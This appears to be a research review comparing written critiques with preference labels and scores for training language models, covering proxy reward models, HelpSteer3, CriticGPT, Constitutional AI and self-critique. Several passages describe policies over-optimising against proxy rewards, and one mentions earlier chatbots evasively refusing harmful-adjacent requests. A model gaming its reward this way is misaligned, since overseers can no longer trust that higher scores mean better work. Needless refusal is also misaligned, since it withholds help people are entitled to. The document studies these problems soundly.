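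A language model served as the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them. The proxy was always built from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

They report results as the share of a performance gap recovered:

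share = (method's score − starting score) / (score after training directly on the expert's scores − starting score)

The expert assigns every score in this formula, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training directly on the expert's scores raised story scores by 39 points and research plan scores by 18, so recovering 80% of the gap for stories means a gain of about 31 points.

| How the proxy learned | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
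|---|---|---|
| Not at all, just the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompting with material from the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, less data | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

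An expert sample is one output that the expert judged. The ratios compare each method with training directly on the expert's scores.

Prompting either turned ten judged examples into a marking guide or put a few of them in the proxy's prompt. It needed few examples but helped only to a limited extent. With research plans, it didn't even beat the proxy that had learned nothing from the expert. Later updates to the prompt helped little, and most of the expert samples went towards choosing between prompts and checking for over-optimisation.

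Fine-tuning needed more data at the start. With a small number of critiques, the Qwen3-8B proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before training. The smallest version that recovered about 80% of the gap used 3,000 initial samples and 1,500 more at each update.

### What the words added to the scores

Ye and Benton also trained a Qwen3-8B proxy to predict the expert's scores without its critiques. This proxy received as many samples as the largest fine-tuning run, 20,000 at the start and 10,000 at each update. The policy still over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, whereas the proxies trained on critiques usually remained useful for 500 to 800 steps.

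In another version, the proxy learned from critiques without scores. It read the expert's critique of a story and wrote its own evaluation. Ye and Benton discarded evaluations that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the remaining evaluations with only the story in its prompt. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on an equal amount of data with both critiques and scores, so the scores apparently added nothing beyond the critiques.

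A short calculation helps explain why a proxy can fail after a good start. If one training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, A_proxy, the expected expert score J changes by about:

ΔJ ≈ step size · E[ R_expert · A_proxy ]

The expert's score should therefore rise as long as the proxy and the expert tend to prefer the same outputs. But this agreement is averaged over the policy's current outputs. Each update to the score-only proxy restored its agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement collapsed as the policy learned to write different ones. The formula also often predicted a gain while the expert's score was falling.

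Critiques may have helped the proxy learn reasons that still applied to the new stories. A proxy that has learned that the expert dislikes clichés can penalise one it has never seen, whereas a proxy trained on scores may have learned only that certain phrases get low marks. A similar effect could explain why Song and colleagues got better results from full critiques than from verdicts alone.

However, the two proxies differed in how they scored as well as in their training data. The one trained on critiques wrote an evaluation before giving a score, while the other produced only a score. Writing an evaluation gives a model more computation and may make its scores harder to exploit, even if it didn't learn from an expert's critiques. A fairer control would be a proxy that writes its own evaluations but learns only from the expert's scores.

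Fresh feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton retrained the policy from the beginning with the proxy saved at each stage. The proxies from the second and third stages recovered the whole gap, but the first, which was based only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories, did not. New preference labels might have helped in a similar way.

The study compares critiques with scores, not preference labels, and its score-only test covers only the stories. It includes two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. The main limitation is that Claude Opus models produced both the feedback and the final scores, so a policy that learned what those models rate highly would do well even if human readers didn't like its stories. A human expert would also write shorter and less consistent critiques, and writing 3,000 of them would take a long time.

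### Cost per minute

Equal numbers of labels and critiques don't cost the same. Scheurer and colleagues timed annotators on posts from a development set of 200, leaving out times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes:

| Task | Average time | Time for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two summaries | 61.5 seconds | 85 hours |
| Write a critique | 182.5 seconds | 253 hours |

Writing one critique took as long as making three comparisons. The true ratio may be higher, because the same person did both tasks for a post, and the time recorded for the first task included reading the post. If the comparison came first, the critique was faster than it would have been on its own.

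This weakens the information argument but doesn't overturn it. A critique that picks out one of 16 faults supplies 4 bits, provided that the critique is right and the model understands it. In the time it takes to write one, an annotator can make three comparisons, which together supply at most 3 bits if they are perfect and at most 0.9 bits if they are 81% accurate. The critique therefore supplies between 1.3 and 4.5 times as much information.

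It also makes the ILF result look worse for critiques. The 5,000 labels beat the 5,000 critiques and took a third of the annotators' time. However, the method using labels also has to generate 64 summaries for every post for as long as the model is in use, whereas the annotation is done only once.

Critiques should take relatively less time than comparisons when outputs are longer. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute and is judging 1,000-word stories. Comparing two stories takes at least eight minutes of reading. Criticising one takes four minutes of reading and perhaps two or three of writing, so the critique could be quicker. BabbleLabble's annotators, by contrast, labelled single sentences, and explaining a label doubled the time.

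A robotics experiment in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) fits this pattern. People taught a robot their preferences either by choosing between movements or by saying how a movement should change. Learning from what they said was 11.3% more time-efficient than learning from their choices, and people rated the results 23.9% higher on average. Two movements take longer to watch than one, just as two stories take longer to read. The result is evidence that critiques can save time, but robot movements have far fewer relevant features than text does.

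Even an efficient method could be expensive if experts have to write the critiques. At three minutes each, 3,000 critiques would take 150 hours, and a useful critique of a short story or research plan would probably take longer than one of a 48-token summary. But if few people can judge the work, a method that needs a tenth as many judgements from them may be the only practical one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

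A fair test would fix the starting model and the annotation time, then vary only the feedback. With the times from the summary study, 250 hours would buy the following:

| Group | Human feedback | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 14,600 comparisons | Preferred and rejected answers |
| Critiques | 4,900 critiques | Critique-guided revisions and drafts |
| Mixture | 7,300 comparisons and 2,450 critiques | Both kinds |
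| No critique | None | Unguided revisions and drafts |
| Swapped critiques | The critiques from the second group, each moved to another draft | Revisions guided by the wrong critique and drafts |

The policy should write all the answers, both drafts and revisions, and every group should train with the same preference-based loss. If a stronger model wrote the revisions, the critique group's gains could come from that model's knowledge rather than the annotators' comments. The last two groups show how much of any gain comes from revision itself.

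A parallel experiment could compare two reward models that both write an evaluation before giving a score. One would learn from critiques and the other only from labels or scores. The same reinforcement learning algorithm would then train a policy with each reward model. This would separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of writing an evaluation, which Ye and Benton's test doesn't do.

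Each model should write one answer per prompt, using prompts that none of them saw in training, and new annotators should compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53% between two methods requires about 2,200 comparisons. The ILF study used 698 test posts, enough to reliably detect only win rates of about 55% or more. Each group would also need several training runs, because reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs.

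The researchers should repeat the test with several annotation budgets and with both short and long outputs. Critiques might well be better for the first ten hours of annotation and labels for the next thousand, because a reward model needs many labels before it is very useful. In the ILF study, the reward model's accuracy was 53.4% with 100 labels, 67.2% with 1,000 and 73.4% with 5,000. A test with only one budget could therefore give a clear result that is wrong for most developers.

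## Can models replace people as the writers of critiques?

On some tasks, models already write better critiques than the people a developer would hire. It is much less clear that those critiques are better for training, because few experiments have compared the two by training the same model on each. A model critic also has no information about what a particular user wanted unless someone has written it down.

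### Collecting critiques from people

Scheurer and colleagues spent about $40,000 on data and evaluations for the ILF summaries, although their annotators had to name only the main shortcoming of each draft. Critiques of code took longer, and the times varied more. Chen and colleagues report that the quickest tenth of their samples took four minutes or less and the slowest tenth took 43 minutes or more, including the time to repair the code. They checked every critique by hand, which was practical because they kept only 195.

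In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale. They took requests from public chatbot conversations, had two models answer each one, and recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries to comment on the answers. Annotators for science and programming needed relevant qualifications. They could check facts online but could not use a language model.

Each comment had to contain 2–10 sentences and begin with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", so it showed how good the response was overall, which the ILF summary critiques often left out. Three to five people commented on each response. The researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, and dropped the response if even these disagreed too much. This left about 245,000 comments on 81,642 responses. Writing the comments would take about 12,000 hours at three minutes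 each, the pace of the ILF summary annotators.

The agreement filter removes careless comments, and Wang and colleagues inspected the outliers and found that they were usually mistaken. But the only annotator to notice a subtle error also looks like an outlier, so the filter may discard some of the most useful criticism.

Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the responses to follow the comments. At first, many ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought was wrong, so some tasks needed a second edit. Each editor also summarised their changes. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to compare these summaries with the comments and removed comments that an edit had apparently not addressed, so even this human dataset depends partly on a model's judgement.

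### What HelpSteer3 taught models

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write comments like the annotators' and another to edit responses using those comments. They tested the pair on Arena Hard, an automatically scored set of difficult requests. Editing Llama 3.3 70B's responses raised its score from 62.4 to 74.8. Editing the responses of a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, raised its score only from 85.0 to 87.0, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two scores overlap.

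The comments had a mixed effect. An editor trained without them scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for a similar editor that used them, though these intervals overlap too. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Many of the trained critic's comments described a response without suggesting any improvement. The researchers estimate that only about two in ten comments were useful.

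They then tested a version of refine-then-imitate training. Nemotron wrote several drafts for each of about 22,000 requests, the critic commented on them, the editor revised them, and another model chose the best result. Three models learned to produce these results directly:

| Model in training | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
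| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

The first two gains are large, but those models were imitating a stronger one and might have improved a lot without any critiques. Nemotron's 3.4-point gain is more informative because the model trained on revisions of its own drafts, but much of that gain could come from selection. The best of 16 unedited Nemotron responses scored 88.5, and the researchers didn't train a model on responses selected this way.

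### The first model critics

Nvidia's critic resembles one that OpenAI researchers trained three years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on human critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

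The model's critiques were helpful less often than human ones, but people found more faults with them than without them. In the main test, writers produced misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and people who could see eight model critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers accepted about the same share of people's critiques as valid in both conditions, 73% and 71%, so the model's critiques don't seem to have made people much less careful.

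Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to detect a flaw with its ability to explain it. They trained the same model to judge whether a summary had a flaw, answering "yes" or "no", and to write critiques. Its yes/no judgements reflected problems that its critiques failed to convey, and they found no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. A model's critique can therefore contain less useful information than its yes/no judgement.

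Revisions guided by the model's own critiques appeared to be better than unguided ones only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several unguided revisions and choosing the best may have been even better.

### Written principles in place of annotators

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed human critiques from the loop altogether. They wanted to make a helpful chatbot harmless without human labels for harm. The first stage of their method has five steps:

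1. The chatbot answers a request designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. It criticises its answer under a written principle, for example one that asks how the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. It revises the answer using that critique.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with other principles drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions.

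In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The chatbot then critiques its answer, describing the hacking as an invasion of privacy that may be illegal, and revises the answer to advise against it. The fine-tuned model learns to give the revised answer directly, as in ILF.

In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices become the training data for a reward model used in reinforcement learning. The critiques mainly improve the model that this stage starts from. Bai and colleagues report that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it rewrote the answer directly.

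People still had considerable influence. They wrote about ten principles and some worked examples, and human labels still determined what counted as helpful. Reading ten principles is much easier than working out what tens of thousands of preference labels have taught a model, and changing the principles doesn't require a new round of annotation. But the researchers acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that further automation could make decisions harder to see.

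They also used the method to correct a problem caused by human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the earlier chatbot often refused to engage. Crowdworkers preferred the new chatbot, but the researchers had now told them to choose the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The comparison therefore shows that the new model better matched the new instructions, but not that model feedback would have outperformed human feedback if the annotators and the model had worked to the same standard.

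### Human and model critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared people with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained through RLHF to criticise code.

Judging a critique is hard without knowing what it missed. For most of the training data, contractors therefore took a program written by ChatGPT, planted a subtle bug in it, and described the bug. They then ranked critiques of the altered program, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, possibly because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

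The human critics came from the pool of contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors who didn't know each critique's source preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT had made on its own. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than people did.

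The planted bugs favour CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on bugs of that kind. A person had already caught every one of the natural bugs, so that set favours human reviewers by leaving out the bugs people tend to miss. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They expect that some people could beat the model.

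Human critiques contained the fewest false alarms, meaning imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT's contained more, though fewer than ChatGPT's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were far more thorough than the contractors' unaided work and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's originals. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

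Longer critiques catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. To control the balance, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 critiques of a program and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques. The best value for training is unknown and probably depends on whether a check such as unit tests can reject the bad revisions that false alarms cause.

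The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor who could see the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" examples. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of showing people the critique, because the 24% covers only examples that CriticGPT had reported a problem in. But it shows that a model can help find errors left in human data.

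The researchers did not train a chatbot on the improved feedback, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent errors. These don't average out over many examples as random human mistakes tend to.

### Training on each kind of critique

In the ILF code study by Chen and colleagues, training with human critiques gave a pass@1 of 36%, compared with 25% for the better of the two versions that used InstructGPT's critiques and revisions. Using InstructGPT's feedback on up to 200 problems helped a little but never matched the result from human critiques.

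The human critiques were clearly better. They addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's, and were nearly three times as long. For one faulty function, InstructGPT wrote only "Great job!" and didn't mention any bug.

The reviser had also changed, so the critiques may not explain the whole difference. InstructGPT often wrote a correct revision after a bad critique, and the unit tests kept incorrect revisions out of training. But the final model still did well when GPT-3.5 wrote the revisions from human critiques. This suggests that those critiques helped, though GPT-3.5 was newer than the InstructGPT version in the study.

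InstructGPT is also a poor guide to how well current models write critiques, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow. In Text2Grad's 2025 summary experiment, human feedback and GPT-4o feedback led to nearly the same score, which is consistent with that expectation. But the score measured only wording overlap, so this is weak evidence that the two were equally useful.

The quality of the critic still matters. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) split critiques into individual claims and judged each one. Critiques that scored better led to better revisions, but the open models of the time often made factual errors.

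### When a model criticises itself

The model in training is the cheapest critic, but it may not recognise its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, reviewed the answer and tried again. In one version, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process once they matched. In the other, the model had no outside information.

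| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds of self-critique | Self-critique, stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Self-critique looks much better than it is when revision stops as soon as the model reaches the correct answer. On common-sense questions with five options each, GPT-3.5 would have corrected half of its wrong answers and reached about 88% accuracy by guessing randomly, up to twice, from the remaining options.

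Without that help, a model can turn right answers into wrong ones. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and d the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy changes by:

(1 − a) · c − a · d

Self-critique raises a model's accuracy only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its accuracy before the critique, c is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and d is the fraction of right answers it spoils. This threshold rises with a, so the critic must be more selective when the model is more accurate. For GPT-4 on school mathematics, a was 0.955, so it had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

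Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier claims for self-critique. When several copies of a model criticised one another, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over the same number of answers, nine. And in a test where the model had to write text containing a list of concepts, the requirements had been clearer in the feedback prompt than in the original one. Making them clearer in the original prompt raised the initial score from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-critique then lowered it to 75.1.

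These results apply less directly to training. A developer can use the correct answers to training problems, though using them would be unfair when measuring how well a model will do on new questions. Critique-GRPO, for example, never revises a right answer, and it improved Qwen3-8B even when the model wrote its own critiques. Self-critique is much riskier for summaries, stories and advice, because there is no answer key to show whether the draft was already good.

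The models in this 2023 test are now old, and reasoning models do some checking before they answer. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell when training penalised words such as "wait" and "check". This suggests that this checking can help, but not that a separate round of self-critique would. GPT-5.2 still abandoned some correct answers when asked whether it was sure. Neither experiment repeats the full 2023 comparison on a current reasoning model.

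### Models in the role of people

Several results that seem to be about human feedback come from models standing in for people:

| Claim | Writer of the critiques | How people would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models resist even good feedback (Jiang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini, with the correct answer | Most critics don't have the answer |
| Models can learn from casual user reactions (Luo and colleagues) | GPT-5-nano, with the correct answer | Users often don't know whether an answer is right |
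| Text feedback improves first attempts (Song and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B | Few people would write out most of a solution |
| A few expert critiques can replace many scores (Ye and Benton) | Claude Opus models | Experts disagree and have less time |
| Stating the fix adds much of the benefit (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash, which had planted the error | Users may notice a problem without knowing the fix |

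These experiments show what a model can learn from critiques of that quality. It would probably learn less from the same number of comments by ordinary users, who know less about the answer and write less carefully.

Simulated critics may, however, make human feedback look less valuable than it is, because a model playing a user has only the request and whatever the researchers give it. A real user may know that the report is for a hostile board, or that the last three suggestions didn't work. In the test with real users' complaints, feedback helped even a strong reviser fix problems that it missed when revising alone. A developer who replaces those users with a model saves money on finding errors the model can detect, but no longer gets complaints that depend on information only the users have.

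Disagreements about values raise a similar problem. A model can apply a rule against insulting language to a million answers, but the rule may not settle whether a blunt review of a bad novel counts as an insult. In that case, the critic model's earlier training determines the answer, and a model trained on its critiques learns that choice along with the rule. People disagree about such cases too, but a developer who collects their critiques can see the disagreement before deciding what to train on.
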